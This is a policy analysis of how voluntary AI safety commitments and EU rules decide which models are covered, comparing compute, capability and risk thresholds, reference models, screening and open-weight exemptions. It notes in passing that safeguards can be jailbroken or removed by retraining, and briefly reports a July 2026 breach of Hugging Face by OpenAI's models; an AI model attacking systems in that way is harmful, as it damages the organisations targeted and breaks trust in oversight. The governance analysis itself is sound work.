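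Theft is a strong reason to disregard a model's safeguards when deciding whether at least some duties apply to it. Classifiers like Fable 5's run alongside the model, so a thief who copied only the weights would get the model without them. A company should therefore protect its weights according to what the model can do without safeguards. The EU Code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment, whatever the model's safeguards, if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing an exempt model, although the exemption doesn't specify whether the model must be inferior in every dangerous skill.

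Under the Code, companies' reports to the EU's AI Office must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from a fully elicited model. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, companies must include a safety margin in case somebody evades or disables the safeguards.

A voluntary commitment would probably work best if it decided coverage by a model's risk before safeguards and set most duties by the risk that remains after them. If the limit is two extra successes a year, both hypothetical models are covered. The closed model falls below the limit once its safeguards are counted, so its developer might only have to keep them working, retest them and report failures. The open model stays above the limit, so its developer has more duties.

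This approach covers more models than a rule based on residual risk, including some with excellent safeguards. The extra burden is acceptable only if models with low residual risk have light duties. Limits on access also count as safeguards, so the assessor should estimate attempts at misuse as if the model were on general release. Otherwise a company could take a very capable model out of scope by promising to give it to only a few customers, then add more later.

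### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) compares four kinds of threshold for biological risks. The table paraphrases that comparison.

| Threshold | What it specifies | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Processing power used in training | Fairly easy to measure | Imperfect proxy for risk |
| Capability | Abilities relevant to a threat | Easier to measure than risk and a better proxy than compute | Less direct than a risk estimate |
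| Outcome | A threat scenario, such as a non-expert making a weapon with AI help | Connects abilities to real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Measures risk directly | Hard to estimate reliably |

The Forum found that its members mostly use capability or outcome thresholds, usually based on the help a model gives people with little training. But information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. The Forum would therefore use such a threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

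The Forum also sees a drawback in fixed baselines such as OpenAI's, which may become too inflexible as the tools available to attackers change.

Koessler and colleagues note that a baseline could exclude AI entirely, or it could include rivals' current models, the company's own earlier models, or even models that rivals are expected to release. They warn that if every company includes its rivals' future models, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

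Risk thresholds are common in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

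A risk threshold for AI would let companies measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. Setting the threshold in advance would make it harder for companies to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. They would also be free to find cheaper or better ways of staying below the threshold.

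The most serious difficulty is estimating the risk, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst harms are rare. The evidence is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and vulnerable targets. A firm risk limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

Choosing the limit is also a moral judgment, and other industries provide only loose guidance. Koessler and colleagues report that accepted risks for an accident killing 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Drafters must also specify which harms count and over what period. A 12-month period would fit a company's annual reviews but could exclude a biological weapon that takes years to develop.

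Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. Their argument is about whether to develop or release a model, but the method also works for deciding which models a commitment covers.

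If there are 1,000 attempts a year and the limit is two extra successes, the formula puts the capability threshold for coverage at an uplift of 0.2 percentage points for a model without safeguards. If safeguards reliably stop 90% of attempts, the model can have an uplift of up to 2 percentage points before its residual risk exceeds the limit. Evaluators can then test for a specific capability, and others can dispute the stated reason for the cut-off.

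### How the EU designates models

EU law combines a compute threshold with individual decisions about models that the threshold misses. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

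High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The underlying definition is therefore a relative threshold, unlike the absolute compute figure.

For an individual decision, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output a model can handle. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment and mentions the model's autonomy, scalability, access to tools, and number of business and end users. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that power AI agents.

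Under the annex as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has proposed a way to measure reach. Its proposal focuses on harms such as bias, which grow as more people use a model even if its capabilities are not at the frontier. A slightly biased model that helps screen millions of job applicants could do more harm than a very biased one with a few hundred users.

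Annex XIII therefore covers more of the risk than a compute count does, but only part of it. Capability and reach are rough proxies for uplift and attempts. None of the criteria covers how well safeguards work, how many people want to misuse the model or how severe the harm would be. A voluntary scheme that borrowed the list would need to add those factors.

Developers can dispute a classification, but the law makes this difficult. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the condition for high-impact capabilities. The developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

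Article 52 does not specify whether safeguards count among these characteristics. A voluntary scheme should decide this in advance, because otherwise a rebuttal could make coverage depend on residual risk again. Permanent limits on what the model can do are a better basis for an exemption than filters that the developer could switch off.

Developers of models that the Commission has designated individually follow a separate procedure. They can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so the result of a successful challenge would be visible.

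The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code also lets companies do less for a model that poses no more risk than one they already understand well. It calls the known model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". Companies compare the two models separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for lighter treatment on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

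A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The company has enough information about how the model works, what it can do and how its safeguards operate. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
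- The company has no other reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions to count as similar enough to the reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. The Code allows small gains in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

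A model that qualifies still needs a risk assessment, but the company can skip some of the most expensive parts. It does not have to bring in independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also does not have to update its report every six months. It might not have to publish a summary of the report either, but it must give the AI Office a justification for the comparison.

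This approach avoids much of the guesswork in a risk formula. The company does not have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, provided the new model is no more useful to them and no easier to misuse than the old one. It also suits a company that releases a cheaper version of an existing model.

The weak point is the reference model, which can qualify without a full assessment under the Code if it was on sale before July 2025. A lack of evidence against it may then be mistaken for evidence that it is safe. Small increases may also accumulate. If a company treats a two-point benchmark gain as minor and uses each new model as the reference for the next, the fifth successor could score ten points higher than the original. The conditions do not clearly rule this out, because each model in the chain could complete its own assessment. A voluntary scheme could prevent it by requiring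 companies to compare each new model with the original.

If a reference model later proves unsafe, the Code gives the company six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months seems long if someone has found a way to remove the reference model's safeguards, since the models that relied on the comparison may share the weakness.

### Screening before full assessment

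A risk-based scope rule can work in two stages. Companies quickly screen every model, then fully assess only those that look potentially dangerous. Otherwise, the rule can look circular, because a company must assess a model to learn whether the commitment requires it to assess the model.

The EU Code uses a similar method for models already within its scope. Companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they define by time, training compute, user access or other measures. Depending on the results, they then do a broader or full assessment.

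Besides training compute and short automated tests, a screen for coverage could use facts the company already knows, such as whether it will publish the weights, roughly how many people will use the model, and whether the model can run code or control other software. Concern about any one of these facts should be enough to justify assessing the model further.

Suppose companies release 200 models in a year, and ten of them warrant coverage. The screen correctly flags nine of those ten, and wrongly flags 19 of the other 190:

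| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants coverage | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Does not warrant coverage | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

Evaluators therefore do 28 full assessments instead of 200, and miss one model that needs coverage. About two-thirds of the models they assess turn out not to need it, because a screen sensitive enough to catch most of the dangerous models also flags many others.

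Reducing the number of assessments matters because skilled evaluators are scarce. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations. At 20 days each, one team would need 560 working days, or a little over two years, for 28 assessments and 4,000 working days for all 200.

A more sensitive screen would find more dangerous models but require more assessments. Suppose it catches all ten but wrongly flags 57 of the other 190. Evaluators would then do 67 assessments, 39 more than with the less sensitive screen, and find one more dangerous model. If an assessment costs $1 million and finding that model prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, the additional $39 million is well spent. The less sensitive screen may be better if each assessment delays a useful product by a month,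 or if there are no more evaluators to hire.

Full assessments also miss some dangerous models. If they identify 90% of those that reach them, the two stages together catch about eight of the original ten. The screen should tolerate more false alarms than the full assessment, because the full assessment can correct a false alarm, but models that the screen clears never reach it.

Random checks of cleared models would help measure the screen's error rate. Assessing 17 of the 172 would give only about a 10% chance of including any particular model, but over several years the checks would show whether the screen was missing more models than its designers expected. A cleared model should also be screened again whenever a capability test would need repeating.

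### When the probabilities are guesses

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, or how much a model would help them. Multiplying several guesses gives a result that looks more scientific than the guesses themselves. A company can also adjust each guess slightly in its own favour and end up with a much lower risk estimate.

A drafter who covers models above some level of hacking skill has assumed something about how many people would misuse that skill and what damage they would do, even without giving explicit estimates. Writing the numbers down lets others see which assumption matters most and argue about it.

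Researchers are also developing more systematic ways to estimate risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides the risk of an attack into parts, including the tactics required, their chances of success and the damage from each successful attack. Researchers first estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each part would change if attackers used a model that achieved a given result, such as a benchmark score, and state how uncertain they are. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to cyberattacks.

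This makes the uncertainty visible, but experts can still share the same mistaken belief. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to push the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. Outside assessors and government estimates would be a further check.

Errors that affect all models equally matter less when the purpose is to compare them. In the earlier example, both models face 1,000 attempts a year. If the true number is 10,000, the closed model adds 10 successes and the open one adds 50, so the open model is still five times as harmful. Errors about uplift or safeguards are more serious because they can affect one model and not the other.

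Deciding whether a model is covered also requires less precision than deciding whether to release it. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of their estimates is correct to within a factor of three, and that their errors are independent. For the closed model after safeguards, three uncertain estimates (attempts, uplift and the share that safeguards fail to stop) give a range of about 0.15 to 6.7 extra successes. The limit of two falls inside that range, so the experts can't tell whether the residual risk is acceptable.

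Before safeguards, only attempts and uplift are uncertain, and the estimate ranges from about 4 to 95. This whole range is above the limit, so the model is covered even though the estimate is very rough. A much weaker model with an uplift of 0.01% would have an estimate of about 0.02 to 0.5 and would clearly be out of scope.

The older open-weight model is a harder case, with a range of about 1 to 24. A cautious rule would cover any model whose range extends above the limit, then let its developer submit evidence that narrows the range. This would give the developer a reason to produce better evidence, because uncertainty alone would no longer keep its model out of scope. If the experts disagree so widely that nearly every model would be covered, the scheme should use a capability threshold for that harm instead.

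## Models behind the frontier

A risk-based rule can cover a model that is behind the frontier, although most voluntary commitments exclude these off-frontier models. Drafters who want to treat them differently from frontier models first have to define how far behind a model must be, and the usual measures of that distance often give conflicting results.

### Measuring the distance

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model on 27 January 2026. Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Its data put Kimi K2.5 at very different distances from the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

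| Measure | Kimi K2.5's distance from the frontier at release |
|---|---|
| Time | GPT-5 had reached a higher score almost six months earlier |
| Score | 6 points below GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Training compute | About 1/86 of Grok 4's |
| Rank | Below at least seven models |

A rule that counted every model within ten points of the best as frontier would include Kimi K2.5. A rule that allowed a lag of at most three months would exclude it, as would one that required at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. The result of a rule based on rank would depend on whether it counted models or developers. Seven models ranked above Kimi K2.5, but they came from only three companies, so Moonshot was about fourth among developers.

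Compute is the least reliable of these measures. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and Grok 4 scored 147.4, but Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but the conclusion holds unless it is far too high. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 took more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 22 points lower. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5.

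Scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's interval runs from about 145 to 155 for Kimi K2.5 and from 151 to 161 for GPT-5.2. The intervals overlap, so a rule with a narrow margin could classify Kimi K2.5 either way.

A lag in months can also look small when the gap in ability is large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first closed model that had reached an open model's score. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A sudden improvement by the leader doesn't change the trailing model's measured lag until somebody measures how long the trailing model takes to reach the new level.

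Experts also apply the label "frontier" differently. Sexton lists DeepSeek V4 among the frontier models of May 2026. The UK's AISI later tested a version of it, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found it matched older closed systems on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a company could use either to argue about whether a commitment covers its model.

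### Behind overall, ahead in one field

A model can be closer to the frontier in the ability that matters most than a single overall measure suggests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with American models. It found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber capabilities resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber capabilities.

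The result can vary even within one field. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks.

A specialised version of a model behind the frontier can take the lead in its specialty. In June 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on it, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). At the time, export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI went ahead with its release.

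GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead of 1.8 points on one benchmark does not prove that it is the better hacker, but it shows that a general ranking is the wrong reason to skip a cyber test. Drafters who use the term "off-frontier" should therefore apply it separately to each field, so that a model can count as behind the frontier in biology but at the frontier in hacking.

### How quickly the ability spreads

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI has repeated the comparison several times and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. AISI published its first estimate for cyber capabilities in the summer of 2026.

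| Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

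These figures do not show open models steadily catching up. The general lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk from an earlier range of six to ten months, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range. The two organisations used different tests, so the cyber lag may not have grown since the summer.

The true gap could be larger than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train on, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can lower a model's score. A planner could reasonably assume a lag of between four months and a year.

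The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several general measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If a dangerous ability spreads at the same rate, then within about a year of its first appearance people will be able to run a model that has it on a home computer, where no company can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

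Costs are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it halves roughly every three months.

Individual cases differ a lot from this average. In the same analysis, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at a steady rate of 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. A commitment based on one rate for every ability would often be badly wrong.

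Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI also had a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A user could make six attempts with Sol for the price of one with GPT-6 Astra. If one attempt has a 10% chance of success, six independent attempts have a 47% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts help an attacker most when it is easy to check which one worked, as it often is with a software exploit.

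### Does a trailing model add much danger?

One view is that a model behind the frontier adds little risk, because anyone who wants to do harm can use a stronger model and defenders have had time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) provides part of the reasoning. As training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given capability, but the developers with the most compute also benefit and usually discover new capabilities first. They can therefore find a dangerous capability and warn others before it spreads.

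Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's discovery and wide access to it an "adaptation buffer". *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) argues that society should use that time to strengthen its defences, because it can't keep a capability scarce for long. Her argument implies that trailing models could still cause harm, but much less if defenders use the time well.

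The opposing view is that a dangerous ability remains dangerous after a better model appears. It may become more dangerous, because it gets cheaper, more people can use it, and some developers who acquire it later guard it less carefully.

How much the buffer helps depends on how fast defenders fix vulnerable systems. Suppose a new model can break into 100,000 systems, and open-weight models catch up after four or seven months, the two ends of AISI's range. If defenders fix half of the remaining systems every two months, 25,000 are still exposed after four months and about 9,000 after seven. If they need six months to fix half, 63,000 are exposed after four months and 45,000 after seven. The defenders' speed matters more than the length of the lag in this example, since fast defenders leave fewer systems exposed after four months than slow ones do after seven.

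Fixing software can briefly help attackers, because open-source projects often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. If the cost fell 13-fold in a year, a similar attack would then cost less than $100, but nobody knows whether exploits will get cheaper as fast as benchmark answers.

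Some facts would favour the reassuring view in a particular case:

- Potential attackers can already use a stronger model, at a similar price and with no stricter safeguards.
- Defenders have installed the relevant fixes, not merely learned that they need them.
- The trailing model is no better than the stronger one at any dangerous task.

The case for continuing to cover a model behind the frontier is stronger if it complies with harmful requests that the best models refuse, or if a lower price brings in attackers who could not previously afford to try. The case is also stronger where defence takes years, as with many biological threats.

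By these tests, an old closed model usually adds little risk once better models with similar safeguards are on sale. An open-weight model with strong hacking skills can still add risk, because Fable 5 is of little use to a criminal if its classifiers block the criminal's requests. The relevant comparison is therefore with the best model the criminal can actually use for hacking.

### The exemption for open-weight models

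Executive Order 14409 selects models by hacking ability, however they are released. The voluntary framework that officials built under it and presented to companies at the White House on 4 August 2026 is narrower. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that it would exempt open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

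The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks", so some closed models may also fall outside it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the companies most likely to take part, and that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to. If two closed models and one open model are equally capable of hacking, the framework might therefore cover only one of the three.

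#### Arguments for the exemption

Supporters of open models argue that they keep the market competitive. The Trump administration's 2025 policy plan called for developers to make such models freely available worldwide (Reuters, *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan*, 2025). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have warned that early restrictions on open models would leave the market to a few closed developers (高, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026). A review of up to 30 days is also a bigger burden for a small company with one product than for Google.

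But leaving open models out may hurt them too. Some officials worry that if only closed models can obtain government recognition, businesses will avoid open models even when they cost less. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports a similar fear among smaller and open-source developers, that the framework will entrench "government-approved" closed models. Competition is therefore a better argument for a quick, inexpensive review than for no review.

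Open models also help defenders. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers without sending sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Cisco's open-weight Antares models look for vulnerabilities in code.

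Henry Papadatos, who leads the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face case is evidence that open models can help a technically skilled defender in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that they can help a small hospital, which may have nobody to set up the model.

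The last argument is that the government would gain little by reviewing a model that anyone can already download. The order's process ends with a restricted release to trusted partners, but a developer cannot restrict a model after publishing it, because there are no accounts to close and no filters it can update.

Before publishing a model's weights, the developer has full control over it. It could give defenders the weights first, delay the release, train the model further to remove a dangerous skill, or offer the model only as a closed service. The developer loses this control after release, which is a reason to test open models earlier. Earlier testing would be consistent with the framework's promise not to restrict models that are already public.

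#### Arguments against it

The main objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. It appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than some other Chinese open models, but that matters less when an attacker can retrain the model.

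Exempting open-weight models also gives a company that expects a difficult review an incentive to publish the weights instead, which would make any dangerous capabilities harder to control. Most companies would lose too much revenue to do this with their flagship model. It would be more tempting for a company that earns its money elsewhere, such as from chips or advertising.

Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American ones. In the CAISI assessment, GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. This gap makes exempting open models less dangerous today, but four to seven months is too short to justify a permanent exemption. A threshold based on capability would already exclude weak open models, so the exemption would affect only open models strong enough to need testing.

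#### Whether it still stands

Officials began to qualify the exemption almost immediately. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 5 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models. About a week later, WIRED reported that a change was almost certain. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of the WIRED report, cites a White House official who expected the framework to include open models within months, once those models matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

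The White House had announced no such change by early December, so the exemption appears to stand. But the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so officials could amend it without outsiders knowing.

Open models may be close to the reported trigger. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June. If open models lag in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, which is Epoch AI's figure, they would reach those levels between October 2026 and January 2027. They could take longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of its trend.

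The official's description doesn't make clear whether the trigger is the fixed ability of Mythos Preview or the ability of the best models at the time. A fixed trigger would cover every American open model that reaches that level. If the trigger rises with the best models, an open model could match Mythos Preview in 2027 and remain exempt because closed models had improved further.

Ending the exemption would still leave out many of the strongest open models, because they come from China and the framework depends on cooperation from American developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." American officials can test such models after publication, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and warn defenders about them. Reviewing an American open model before release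 is most useful if the model is better at something dangerous than the Chinese models anyone can already download.

A better rule would drop the exemption and apply the same capability threshold to open and closed models. Officials could limit the burden on small developers by starting with a short automated test and asking for the full 30 days only if a model did well on it.

### Five models under four rules

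Five invented models show how much the choice of rule matters. Each has a general score and a score for its most dangerous skill in either hacking or biology, both out of 100.

| Model | General score | Training compute (FLOP) | Most dangerous skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New closed flagship | 95 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| Last year's closed flagship | 80 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 70 |
| Small distilled model | 78 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 45 |
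| Open-weight model a few months behind | 85 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 75 |
| Specialised biology model | 20 | 2 × 10²³ | 85 |

The generation rule covers models that match or exceed the best general-purpose model now available. The compute rule covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the capability rule covers models that score at least 60 in a dangerous skill.

The risk rule covers a model that would add more than $20 million of expected harm a year, ignoring its safeguards. The estimates multiply attempts, uplift and severity, and compare each model with the tools and defences that exist today.

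| Model | Attempts a year | Uplift | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New closed flagship | 1,000 | 2% | $10 million | $200 million |
| Last year's closed flagship | 1,000 | 0.1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Small distilled model | 10 million | 0.01% | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Open-weight model a few months behind | 1,000 | 1% | $10 million | $100 million |
| Specialised biology model | 10 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $100 million |

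The four rules then give these results:

| Model | Generation | Compute | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New closed flagship | In | In | In | In |
| Last year's closed flagship | Out | In | In | Out |
| Small distilled model | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Open-weight model a few months behind | Out | Out | In | In |
| Specialised biology model | Out | Out | In | In |

All four rules cover the new flagship, which is the model that negotiators usually have in mind.

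The two absolute thresholds still cover last year's flagship because its compute and capabilities have not changed. The generation rule drops it because a better model exists. The risk rule drops it because defenders have fixed many of the flaws it can find and the open-weight model offers most of the same help. If defenders had not fixed those flaws, the flagship's added harm could still exceed the risk rule's limit.

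The distilled model is too weak at hacking and biology for the capability rule to cover it. But it is cheap enough for criminals to write ten million personalised scam messages, which would cost too much with a stronger model. Only the risk rule counts this harm. Drafters could add a fraud test to the capability rule, although covering the model may not be the best response. Sexton favours holding people responsible for how they use AI in cases such as scams. He cites the Take It Down Act, a US law that punishes people who distribute non-consensual intimate images without restricting the tools they use.

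The open-weight model is the most serious omission from the generation and compute rules. It is ten points behind the leader and was trained with about 1/60 of the leader's compute, yet it adds ten times as much harm as last year's flagship. The 2023 rule that compared a new model with its developer's previous best might have covered it, depending on the developer's earlier models.

The biology model fails any test of general ability and uses very little compute. Few people would try to misuse it, and the chance that it makes the difference in any one attempt is only 0.1%. The risk rule still covers it because a single success would be so harmful. If that chance were really 0.01%, the model's added harm would be $10 million and the risk rule would leave it out. The capability rule doesn't depend on that guess, so it is safer for rare and catastrophic harms.

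For these five models, a capability rule covers the three most dangerous ones and requires the least guesswork. It also covers last year's flagship, which is a reason to decide when coverage ends.

### When a covered model should leave scope

The release of a better model is a poor reason to end coverage, because it doesn't change what the old model can do. A fixed term, such as two years, is easier to plan around, but it also doesn't depend on what the model can do. Defenders may need three months to deal with one ability and ten years to deal with another.

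A company that stops selling a model removes most opportunities for misuse, but it may still keep the weights on its servers. It needs to protect those weights from theft until it deletes them or they become worthless to an attacker.

It makes more sense to end each duty separately, when it no longer prevents enough harm to justify its cost. For example, suppose good security for last year's flagship cuts the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1%, and a theft would lead to $10 million of added harm. The security then prevents $400,000 of expected harm a year and is worth keeping if it costs less than that. Once public models match the old flagship at every dangerous task, stealing it would add almost no harm, and the special security can end.

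Other duties would end at different times:

- **Testing before release** ends at release, but starts again if the developer makes a substantial update.
- **Filters and monitoring for misuse** continue while the company offers the model, unless new tests show that it is safely below the capability threshold or that removing them would add very little risk.
- **Incident reporting** costs little and can continue for as long as people use the model.

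A developer can't control or recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded, so removing the model from its website should not end coverage. The developer can still publicly disclose newly discovered dangers and help defenders prepare for them. Those duties could end when the model no longer gives attackers anything useful that other public tools don't.

A company that wants to remove a model from scope should test it again with current tools and ample computing power, because the original score may now be too low. The exit threshold should also be lower than the entry threshold. If models enter scope at 60 points and the test has a three-point margin of error, an unchanged model could score 61 one year and 59 the next. An exit threshold of 50 would prevent it from moving in and out of scope by chance.

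A model can become less dangerous without changing if society becomes better protected. For example, if the makers of an operating system fix a whole class of flaws and nearly all users install the update, models that exploit those flaws are less dangerous. The scheme should then raise the threshold for every model with that skill, because exempting only one company's model would leave equally harmless rivals covered. An exempted model should be covered again if a new tool or fine-tuning method makes it dangerous again.

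## Who decides, what is published and how the line is moved

Somebody has to set a threshold, apply it to particular models and change it when it stops working. Developers, governments and outside assessors would bring different knowledge and interests to these jobs, and their mistakes would be discovered in different ways.

### Developers, governments and outside assessors

The Seoul commitments mostly let the developer decide which models are covered. The developer has the weights, the training records and its own unpublished test results, and it can check a model at any point during training. But it knows much less about who is planning an attack or which hospitals run outdated software.

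A developer usually gains from a narrow scope, because covered models cost more to release and may launch later. If a new flagship model would earn $5 million a day, a 30-day wait would postpone $150 million of revenue. But a market leader can gain from a wide scope, because it can easily afford testing costs that may severely harm a start-up.

If a developer wrongly leaves a dangerous model out of its commitments, outsiders usually find out only after release, through independent tests or an incident. If the company uses the model only internally, the error may never become public unless an employee reports it. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their approach, so critics can at least compare one company's thresholds with another's, as METR did with 12 policies.

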